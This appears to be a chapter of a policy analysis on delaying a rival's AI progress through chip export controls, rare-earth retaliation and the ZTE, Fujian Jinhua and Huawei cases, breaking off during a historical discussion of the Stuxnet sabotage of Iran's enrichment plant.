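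Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, July 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) likewise found that more buyers had licenses but almost none had received chips. ByteDance and the internet company Tencent got their first deliveries in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each could apparently buy up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

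Other reports give much larger numbers. From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Approved chips had not necessarily shipped, which explains how exports could still be minimal in July. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for China to admit them. That is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of such chips to China for the quarter to October 25 and very little before that. For 600,000 chips, this would be $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs. Either the stockpile is smaller than reported or most of it reached Hong Kong without Nvidia recording it as a sale to China.

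Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why or for how long.

### Where Chinese companies get their compute

Nobody outside China knows how much compute it has. A 2025 survey by the research group Epoch AI found that about 75 percent of the performance of large AI computers was in the United States and 15 percent in China, but it covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated that nearly a quarter of China's compute is rented abroad and another fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If that is right, China gets more than two fifths of its compute by getting around the controls.

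ChinaTalk similarly estimates that rented capacity makes up about a fifth of the total. The share rises to a third among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk puts this third at about 1.2 million H100s, roughly the compute that the American company Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

The estimates differ more on the total than on the share, which suggests that the share is better known. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, reports that the Institute for Progress expected China to reach the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's figures, which it calls illustrative, imply 3.6 million in the large clusters alone.

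The rented computers are easy to locate. Three data center sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants. Smuggled chips are harder to find. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace them through university purchases, transshipment via Southeast Asia and a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips.

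The rest comes from older stocks, legal imports and Chinese factories. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and the state-backed company SMIC manufactures them. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C has about four fifths of the H100's TPP, so meeting that plan would add the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, well under half of the rented capacity ChinaTalk estimated. Yields, the share of chips that turn out usable, were also low. The *Financial Times* put them at close to 40 percent in February 2025, double the level a year earlier.

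Memory may now limit Huawei's production of AI chips more than the supply of processors from SMIC does, because each chip needs both. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, with help from former ASML engineers. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Factories would then have to mass-produce the chips at an acceptable cost, which took ASML and its customers many years after their first prototypes.

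### How many months the controls cost

ChinaTalk estimates how many months the new rule will delay the growth of Chinese companies' compute. Each 10% of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so the six months in the article's title would require it to stop about half. The share it stops depends on how many licenses BIS grants and how many data centers evade the rule. Variation in that share accounts for about half of the spread in the model's results.

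A simpler calculation gives delays of the same size. Suppose the compute available to Chinese companies for training large models doubles every year, and they suddenly lose the third of it that they rent. They would regain their old level after log₂(3/2) = 0.58 years, or seven months. If they lost half of their rented compute, which is a sixth of the total, the delay would be log₂(6/5) = 0.26 years, or about three months. ChinaTalk's figure for the same loss is higher, probably because the rule also prevents rentals that the companies would have added by 2028.

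The delay in what Chinese models can do may be shorter than this delay in compute. ChinaTalk expects it to be, because a follower can learn from what the leader has done and train its models on the leader's outputs.

Researchers have also measured the gap between models directly. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the previous year consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones.

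Neither the four-month figure nor the four-to-seven-month figure measures the effect of export controls. Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, and some open models are American while some closed ones are Chinese. The UK institute compared countries more directly, but used only two models in one field. Both figures also cover Chinese companies that have been getting around the controls. Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. If an effective ban would have prevented that, Kimi K3's position is weak evidence of what such a ban would do.

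The effect of the controls is hard to measure, mainly because nobody knows how far behind China would be without them. If American companies would have led by two months anyway because of their money and experience, a six-month gap means the controls have set China back four months, but if they would have led by six, the controls have not set it back so far. Rules also take a long time to have an effect, as DeepSeek's use of H800s shows. A company can train for years on chips it bought before a ban, so the gaps measured in 2026 partly reflect purchases made in 2023.

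Forecasts for 2027 are worse for China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI" means AI.) If Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Its newest model would then be six months old on average instead of three, so customers would be using older models even if each one matched its rivals at release.

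The controls would hurt some Chinese AI companies more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to own large stocks of Nvidia chips and have other income, though Tencent's president has said that training will slow down. Moonshot and Zhipu lose money and need new models to attract investors. Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar said that for such companies "stalling out is an existential risk." The controls might therefore put one of them out of business but only delay China's progress in AI, particularly if that company's engineers moved to Alibaba or Tencent.

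### Holding China back or helping it substitute

Supporters of the controls can point to these delays and to the trouble Chinese companies take to avoid the controls. If Huawei's chips were good enough, companies would have little reason to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's or train models in Thailand. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years.

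Opponents argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a large home market without Nvidia, which they could not have won for themselves. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the controls. A protected Huawei can sell in volume, use the revenue to improve its chips and later export them. There is some evidence for this. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, and Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. But Huawei has good reason to announce progress, and a finished design does not solve the memory shortage.

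China's handling of the H200 weakens both arguments. If 600,000 of these chips are in Hong Kong, the Chinese government could let them into mainland China at any time, which would add about half the processing performance of all the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. It is keeping them out during a shortage so that companies will buy Chinese chips. Part of the delay is therefore China's own choice, and the American ban cannot be the only thing protecting Huawei. China had also been spending heavily on its own chip industry since 2014, eight years before the controls began.

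Both sides can be right, at different times. The controls leave Chinese companies with less compute now, but they also make domestic chips easier to sell, which probably means China will stop needing American chips sooner. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, the United States will have used up much of its leverage. If China needs until 2030 or later to develop EUV lithography, the controls could keep delaying it by months throughout the period in which Hendrycks and colleagues fear a bid for superintelligence.

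China may need eight years or more after 2022 to replace the machines it cannot buy, but its models have remained only months behind. It has made up most of the difference by renting and smuggling chips and by using training methods that need fewer of them.

### China's answer with rare earths

China has retaliated repeatedly, which a player who has been hit in the standard truel cannot do. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened the chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licenses for seven rare earths, a group of metals important for strong magnets. That October it added five more and extended its controls to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, copying the American foreign direct product rule. China refines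 more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), so other countries had few alternatives.

China's response worked quickly. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, at the end of October, China suspended its October measures for a year. In return, the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule had targeted hundreds of Chinese companies and lasted about six weeks.

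Like the chip controls, the Chinese measures are easy to suspend and restore. China has extended the suspension of its October rare-earth controls only until January 10, 2027, and of its ban on gallium and the other metals only until January 27. Meanwhile, exporters still need a license for each sale of the first seven rare earths, and no Chinese company may sell the banned metals to the American military, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) explains. Despite the truce, rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75 percent below their earlier level, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate cited in CNN's Japanese-language report *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示*.

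China's rare-earth controls directly hurt makers of cars, wind turbines and missiles, not American AI companies. Those manufacturers then complain to the same government that restricts the chips. This is deterrence by punishment, and it has limits too. When the United States restricted rented compute in November 2026, China threatened countermeasures but extended its truce. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Xi's best option was to keep Trump friendly and hold off on new rare-earth controls. Such a threat also weakens with use, because every interruption gives buyers a reason to open mines and refineries elsewhere, just as the chip controls help Huawei.

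### Dependence on Taiwan

The American chip controls depend heavily on factories in Taiwan. TSMC makes the H200 there, along with most of the world's advanced AI chips. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Varas et al., 2021) estimated that Taiwan had 92 percent of the capacity for the most advanced processors and South Korea had the rest. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its production is still in Taiwan.

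Because TSMC makes so much of the AI chip supply, the United States can cut off a Chinese designer by restricting TSMC. For the same reason, a war or blockade around Taiwan would cut American companies off from most new chips. China would lose imports too, but the tighter the American controls, the fewer imports it would lose. If China gets its AI chips from SMIC, it could see the destruction of Taiwan's factories as hurting mainly the United States.

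Even that would work slowly at first. American companies would keep their existing chips, which far outnumber China's, and would lose only additions and replacements. If the Taiwanese factories were out of action for several years, China could use the time to catch up, as long as it could keep its own factories running. But those also depend on foreign machines and on foreign engineers to maintain them, and a war over Taiwan would probably end what remains of that supply.

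### Laws, tracking and remote switches

A control that the president can lift quickly is a weak basis for any plan that depends on a lasting delay. Congress is trying to make the controls harder to lift. In December 2026 its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking machines. American negotiators weakened its ban on servicing the machines China already has, so companies would need permission to do so. The defense bill has not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

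The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Beijing cannot be made to appear next to a server in Singapore.

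Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to install its own tracking software. Tracking shows where a chip has gone, which helps investigators and discourages dealers, but it doesn't stop a chip that has reached China from running.

Some proposals would let the seller disable chips it has already sold. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024), a RAND study, describes a chip that works only for a set amount of computing before it needs a new license code. If the seller withholds the code, the chip stops, wherever it is. This would remove the main weakness of export controls, that they cannot affect what the target already has. Withholding the code would be more like a strike on a data center, but it would cause no injuries or physical damage, and the attacker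 could undo it by sending the code.

The United States could not expect to use such a switch many times, because buyers who learned of it would look for other suppliers, and the chips China makes for itself would be unaffected. Suspicion alone can drive buyers away. In July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did and argued that no chip should have a kill switch, because hackers could find it too. If they did, the state that had put the switch in most of the world's AI chips would have the most to lose.

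## Companies cut off from American technology: ZTE, Fujian Jinhua and Huawei

Before the United States restricted chip sales to China as a whole, it cut off individual Chinese companies from American technology. In 2018 and 2019 these included ZTE and Huawei, which make phones and telecommunications equipment, and Fujian Jinhua, which was about to start making memory chips. ZTE stopped work within weeks and resumed in the summer of 2018. Jinhua never began its planned production. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in one year and later returned to nearly its previous level.

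BIS put Jinhua and Huawei on its Entity List, so anyone supplying them with American goods, software or technology must apply for a license. It issued ZTE a stricter denial order, which normally allows no exceptions. The order also forbids the company to deal in American goods it has already received, so stockpiled parts are of little use.

### ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE admitted to 380 violations of American export law, many involving sales to Iran, and agreed to pay penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a seven-year ban on supplying the company, but suspended it on condition that ZTE told the truth and broke no more rules. ZTE said it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees, but it had sent no letters of reprimand and had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. BIS activated the ban on April 15, 2018, and it was to last until March 2025, as Covington's *Department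 of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018) explains.

ZTE had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security why the company would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid reprimanding some employees. The bureau replied in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* that ZTE had knowingly taken such risks before. This raises doubts about any plan to deter by threatening destruction, since ZTE understood the threat and misbehaved anyway. That may be because the managers who protected their colleagues were not thinking about the company's survival.

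American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to a commentary on the legal site JD Supra. These included the Qualcomm processors in its phones, which ZTE could not sell without processors, so losing about a quarter of its components was enough to stop production. The company still had enough cash, but on May 9, 24 days after the order, it told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its major operating activities had ceased.

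Four days later President Trump said he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. Under a June 8 settlement, ZTE paid $1 billion, placed another $400 million in escrow and accepted ten years of probation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the ban on July 13, 89 days after it began. *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018) notes that members of both parties in Congress wanted to reinstate it. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan that year but made a profit the next, and by 2021 its revenue was higher than before the ban.

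ZTE recovered because the United States let it buy American parts again. It had not found replacements, so its 89 days don't show how long that would have taken. If the ban had stayed in force, it might well have destroyed ZTE, as the company had warned.

### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua is a state-owned company in the southeastern province of Fujian. In 2018 it was finishing a factory for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC was developing the manufacturing process for it. The American memory maker Micron had accused both companies of stealing its trade secrets.

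BIS added Jinhua to the Entity List on October 30, 2018, and said it would presume that license applications should be denied. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), it did so because the new factory threatened the long-term survival of American companies that supplied memory for military systems. *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* (Lawder, 2018) reported that officials feared Jinhua would flood the market with cheap chips.

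A new chip factory needs the manufacturers of its machines to send engineers to install and adjust them, and then to keep supplying parts. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the leading American toolmakers, withdrew their staff within days of the listing, and UMC suspended its development work. Three months later, according to the hardware site TechPowerUp, the *Financial Times* reported that Jinhua could not import the parts and tools it needed. The company had no earlier product to sell while it looked for other suppliers. Its state owners could give it money but had no equivalent machines.

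The United States had also charged Jinhua with economic espionage. In February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco found the company not guilty because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. The verdict came more than five years after BIS listed Jinhua and did not cancel the listing. BIS can list a company without a conviction if it reasonably believes the company poses a significant risk to national security.

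The factory survived, and Huawei seems to have put it to use. Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* cites a report that Huawei engineers had arrived to help restart production, but of processors rather than memory. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says the factory now uses 40,000 to 50,000 wafers (silicon discs, each cut into many chips) a month to make an older type of DRAM, and that about 90 percent of the output goes to Huawei.

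Other accounts disagree. Sinolytics' *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight* says Jinhua has made little progress, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production* leaves it out. Tom's Hardware acknowledges that its capacity figures come largely from anonymous reports. Outsiders could easily miss a factory that sells almost all its output to one sanctioned customer, so the higher figures could be right. If they are, the American action delayed Jinhua by several years and turned it into a supplier for another company the United States was trying to weaken.

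### Huawei

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the damage was small at first. Huawei's revenue grew by 19 percent that year and reached a record 891 billion yuan in 2020. The listing did not cover foreign products with little American content, so TSMC could keep making the processors that Huawei designed for its phones. Huawei also used the time to stockpile, increasing its inventories by about 73 percent in 2019, to roughly 167 billion yuan.

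The United States closed this gap in two steps. In May 2020 it applied the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, and in August it extended the rule to almost any chip made with American technology. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei in mid-September, 16 months after the original listing. In November Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group led by a company owned by the city of Shenzhen, and as a separate business Honor could buy chips again.

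Huawei's revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, to 637 billion yuan, and barely rose in 2022. It shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and, by industry estimates, about 35 million in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor. Even then the United States had not cut Huawei off completely. BIS let Qualcomm sell it processors for older 4G phones, and between November 2020 and April 2021 approved licenses worth $61 billion for its suppliers, though they may not have used them all.

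In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in China. The phone surprised analysts and American officials, according to Fortune (2025). SMIC made the chip with a 7-nanometer process, using machines it had bought abroad. TSMC had made 7-nanometer chips for Huawei's phones in 2018 and 5-nanometer ones in 2020. Huawei therefore needed three years to replace TSMC, and SMIC's process was about five years behind TSMC's.

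Huawei's sales recovered more fully than its technology. Zhang (2026) reported in *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’* that revenue grew 22 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025. The 2025 total of 880.9 billion yuan was still about 1 percent below the 2020 record, so the company had lost five years of growth. Lim (2026) reported in *Huawei nears record revenue amid ongoing US export controls* that Huawei also regained first place in the Chinese phone market in 2025.

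Meanwhile, Huawei spent heavily on replacing what it could no longer buy. Huawei (2026) reports spending 192.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than a fifth of its revenue.

### Why the results differed

| | ZTE | Fujian Jinhua | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply that mattered most | Phone processors and other American parts | Chipmaking machines and service | Advanced chips from TSMC |
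| Time from first measure to serious damage | Under a month | About three months | 16 months |
| Later American concessions | Ended the ban | None | Licensed some older chips |
| Result | Resumed work in 2018 | Never began its planned production, but reportedly makes memory for Huawei | Revenue close to its record by 2025 |

All three companies depended on a chokepoint, which explains why the measures hurt them but not why the results were so different. Cash does not explain the difference either. ZTE had enough cash but stopped operating anyway, because nobody could legally sell it what it needed. Cash was more useful to Huawei, which had 16 months to spend it on chips.

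Huawei also had revenue from network equipment, which fell only about 7 percent in 2021 and helped pay for the search for new suppliers. A company that makes only one product has no such income when it can no longer get an essential component. Jinhua was even worse off because it had not yet started selling anything.

State support could not save Jinhua in 2018, but it mattered more over a longer period. Chinese governments financed SMIC, which eventually made Huawei's processors, and helped Honor escape the restrictions by buying it from Huawei. Diplomatic support was the most valuable kind for ZTE, because China could bargain for the company as part of a wider trade dispute and the US president, who could lift the ban, wanted a deal.

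These three cases differ in too many ways to show which cause mattered most. A fourth company, YMTC, allows a closer comparison with Jinhua. It makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. Unlike Jinhua, YMTC already had a working factory and customers when BIS put it on the Entity List, in December 2022. By the second quarter of 2026 it ranked third in the world by shipments, ahead of Japan's Kioxia, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

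YMTC also had better Chinese machines to choose from than Jinhua did four years earlier, so its working factory may not fully explain why it fared better. But the comparison suggests that this kind of attack does most harm just before production begins, when the target has spent its money and still depends on outside engineers to make the factory work.

### Losing a company and losing a country

China stayed in the DRAM business after Jinhua's failure because another company, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), had been building a factory at the same time. CXMT, then called Innotron, was founded in the eastern city of Hefei in 2016. I-Connect007's *Major Chinese Memory Companies Arrange Trial Production to Begin in 2H18*, published before the listing, forecast that both companies would begin trial production in the second half of 2018.

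The United States did not list CXMT when it listed Jinhua, and CXMT could buy American machines freely for the next four years. It could make 40,000 wafers a month in 2020. By the end of 2025 it was making 240,000 a month, or 720,000 a quarter, according to *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (Maruccia, 2026). Its share of the world's DRAM revenue rose from 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 9 percent a year later.

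When a country loses its best company, its most advanced technology is set back by at most that company's lead over the next one, provided the next one survives. Jinhua had no clear lead over CXMT, so its loss probably delayed China's most advanced DRAM very little. The same limit doesn't apply to how much memory China could make.

Suppose Jinhua had reached 45,000 wafers a month by 2020 and then stopped growing, while CXMT grew as it actually did. China would have had 85,000 wafers a month in 2020 instead of 40,000. CXMT's output doubled about every 23 months, so it needed log₂(85/40) × 23 = 25 months to make up the difference. At the end of 2025, China would have had 285,000 wafers a month instead of 240,000, a gap CXMT could close in log₂(285/240) × 23 = 6 months.

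The lack of Jinhua's factory therefore set China back about two years at first, but the delay shrank to half a year as the rest of the industry grew. It would be longer if Jinhua had kept expanding, and shorter if Jinhua had competed with CXMT for the same engineers, machines and subsidies, in which case Jinhua's failure helped CXMT.

A comparison with forecasts from the time gives a much longer delay, but it is misleading because most of the shortfall came from the difficulty of making DRAM. The I-Connect007 article forecast that Jinhua and Innotron (now CXMT) would together have a capacity of 250,000 wafers a month in 2020 or 2021. China reached that level only around the end of 2025. But even if Jinhua had been expected to supply half of this capacity, CXMT fell two thirds short of its own half in 2020, when nobody had cut it off.

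The United States cut off Jinhua but left CXMT, its nearest substitute, alone, so CXMT's rise also doesn't prove that China could have replaced Jinhua under a wider attack. The national controls of October 2022 were harder to escape because they restricted the machines that every Chinese chipmaker needs. CXMT has kept growing under them, but the financial firm Nomura estimates that CXMT's technology is still at least three years behind the leaders. The Korea Times reports another analyst's estimate that CXMT gets only 65 percent as much memory from each wafer.

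Counterpoint Research (2026) suggests that the restrictions could backfire. Without the best lithography machines, CXMT has to develop new chip designs that its rivals may postpone to protect their investment in existing equipment, and it could then overtake them. But Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told The Korea Times that the remaining gap is hard to close. So far CXMT has tested prototypes of its new design, and Nomura expects volume production only in 2027 or 2028.

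A country can nevertheless drop out of an industry. Counterpoint Research reports that Taiwan's DRAM makers fell below 15 percent of the world market in 2008, could not pay for the next generation of factories and shrank to about 3 percent. Nobody had attacked them, but they had fallen too far behind to earn the money they needed to catch up. A delay can force a company out of an industry in the same way if it leaves the company unable to afford the next step.

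CXMT is below that 15 percent, but Chinese governments helped finance its start, and the AI boom has since made memory very expensive. CXMT made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan in one quarter of 2026. *A Chinese chip maker's shares surged 466% in its first day* (Chan, 2026) reports that its stock market debut in July made it the most valuable company listed in mainland China. Memory prices will probably fall again, and CXMT may then need the state's money. Falling behind doesn't have to put it out of business as long as the government is willing to pay.

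The Chinese government can also retaliate on behalf of its companies. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips, which left more of the Chinese market to CXMT and other suppliers. Chan reports that by 2026 some American lawmakers wanted to stop American companies from buying CXMT's memory. The United States had acted against Jinhua eight years earlier to protect its own memory makers, and it now faced much the same problem with CXMT, a larger company.

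AI developers may be even easier for a country to replace than memory makers, since they don't need their own factories. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but Zhipu kept releasing models. Even if a measure closed Zhipu, China would lose at most Zhipu's lead over the next Chinese developer, unless the measure also stopped the others.

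## Covert sabotage: Stuxnet and attacks on AI training

The United States announced its measures against ZTE, Jinhua and Huawei, but saboteurs work in secret, partly to avoid retaliation and partly because victims who don't know why their machines are failing take longer to fix them. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, a computer worm the United States and Israel built to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment. International inspectors visited the Iranian plant throughout the attack, so outsiders can check how much harm the worm did.

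### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the lighter isotope that reactors and bombs need. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that a Dutch agent installed the Stuxnet worm at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in autumn 2007. The worm drove centrifuges outside their safe limits while showing the operators normal readings. It damaged the machines gradually so that the engineers could not find the cause, and it went undetected for about three years.

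The attackers hoped to slow enrichment long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, adds that Israel was pressing to bomb Natanz and that President Bush wanted an option besides supporting an air strike or relying on talks alone. A modest delay could therefore be very useful to the United States if it also persuaded Israel to wait.

### How much time Iran lost

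The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported every three months how many cascades were working. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used these reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its 8,692 installed centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Up to 10 percent of the machines broke in a normal year, so losing more than that in a few months was unusual. Albright and his colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack, and they considered badly made parts as another possible cause.

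Yet the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, probably in part because most of the centrifuges Iran disconnected were already idle. Most of the known damage was in one section with 18 cascades. Inspectors found 12 of these enriching uranium in June 2009, but only six in November. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, while six were still enriching. Iran had also designed the plant so that workers could quickly replace centrifuges, which broke often.

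*Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) put production over the following year at about 150 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month. If the attack had deprived Iran of a tenth of that amount every month for a year, the total loss would have been 180 kilograms, a delay of about five weeks at the plant's rate of production.

American officials claimed much more. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that internal Obama administration estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years. At 150 kilograms a month, an 18-month delay would mean Iran produced 2,700 kilograms less uranium, far more than the loss of 1,000 mostly idle machines can explain. The officials may have counted centrifuges that Iran would otherwise have installed, or the time its engineers spent looking for faults. They had secret intelligence that could support such an estimate, but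 also a reason to present their operation as a success.

Albright and his coauthors reached a more mixed conclusion in February 2011. They called the effect "significant," according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). But in a passage quoted by the Iran Times, they wrote that the worm had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 without delaying the growth of Iran's uranium stock. They also thought Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had already used enough for 9,000 installed machines, about 1,000 lost to ordinary breakage and another 1,000 lost to Stuxnet, which left enough for only 1,000 to 4,000 more. If Iran could not buy more material, the attack could have mattered more than it appeared to from the output figures.

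Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, doubted that Stuxnet had achieved even this much. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she argued that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and that the attack may have helped Iran on balance. One reason, according to Datamation, was that it revealed weaknesses in Iranian plants that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. She also thought the attack was badly timed. In a passage quoted by Firstpost, she wrote that a cyberattack could have given other countries valuable time if Iran had already been making weapons-grade uranium, but it was not doing so in 2009 and 2010.

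Her point about timing is strong, because a few weeks matter much more to a country a few months from a bomb than to one years away. The claim that Iran gained from the attack is harder to support. Production rose, but Albright and Walrond found that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to achieve it, 5,860 for the 150 kilograms a month. Each machine was producing less, although nobody has shown that Stuxnet caused the decline.

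The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2013) used the case to dispute the idea that hacking gives weak states an advantage over strong ones. He argued that Stuxnet was so complex to develop that such weapons mainly add a little to the power of states that are already strong. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, he wrote that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment at best. Cato lists Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium as 839 kilograms in 2008 and 8,271 in 2013. Iran agreed to freeze parts of its program in November 2013, as the attackers had wanted, but by then more than three years had passed since the damage and its stock was nearly ten times as large as in 2008.

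In *Stuxnet's Secret Twin*, Langner (2013) drew the opposite lesson, that cyberweapons work and will have a critical impact on military strategy. Stuxnet proved that software could break machinery inside a closed and guarded plant, but the output figures show that this was not enough to stop the program.

### Why hidden damage tends to be small

Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen reviews, argues that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, and he later added secrecy. An attacker who improves one usually loses some of the others. Stuxnet fits this well. If it had destroyed every centrifuge in a week, the engineers would have known something was wrong and looked for the cause. To stay hidden, it had to do damage at a rate they could mistake for ordinary breakage, and Iran could replace machines at about that rate.

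Jason Healey accepts the trade-off but thinks such attacks could achieve more than it implies. An attacker can hit many systems at once and repeat the attack. States may also have held back so far because the stakes were low. A government that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence might accept a far greater risk of discovery than the United States did at Natanz.

Stuxnet left Iran able to retaliate. Some of the scholars Aanonsen cites say it led Iran to invest heavily in its own hackers. In 2012 malware erased data on about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran.

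Later saboteurs at Natanz attacked Iran's ability to rebuild as well as its centrifuges. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges, and another explosion cut the site's power the following April, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Losing the assembly plant slows every later repair, so it can delay the program longer than losing finished centrifuges of the same value. The program still survived, and the United States and Israel later bombed it.

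### Malware that falsified results

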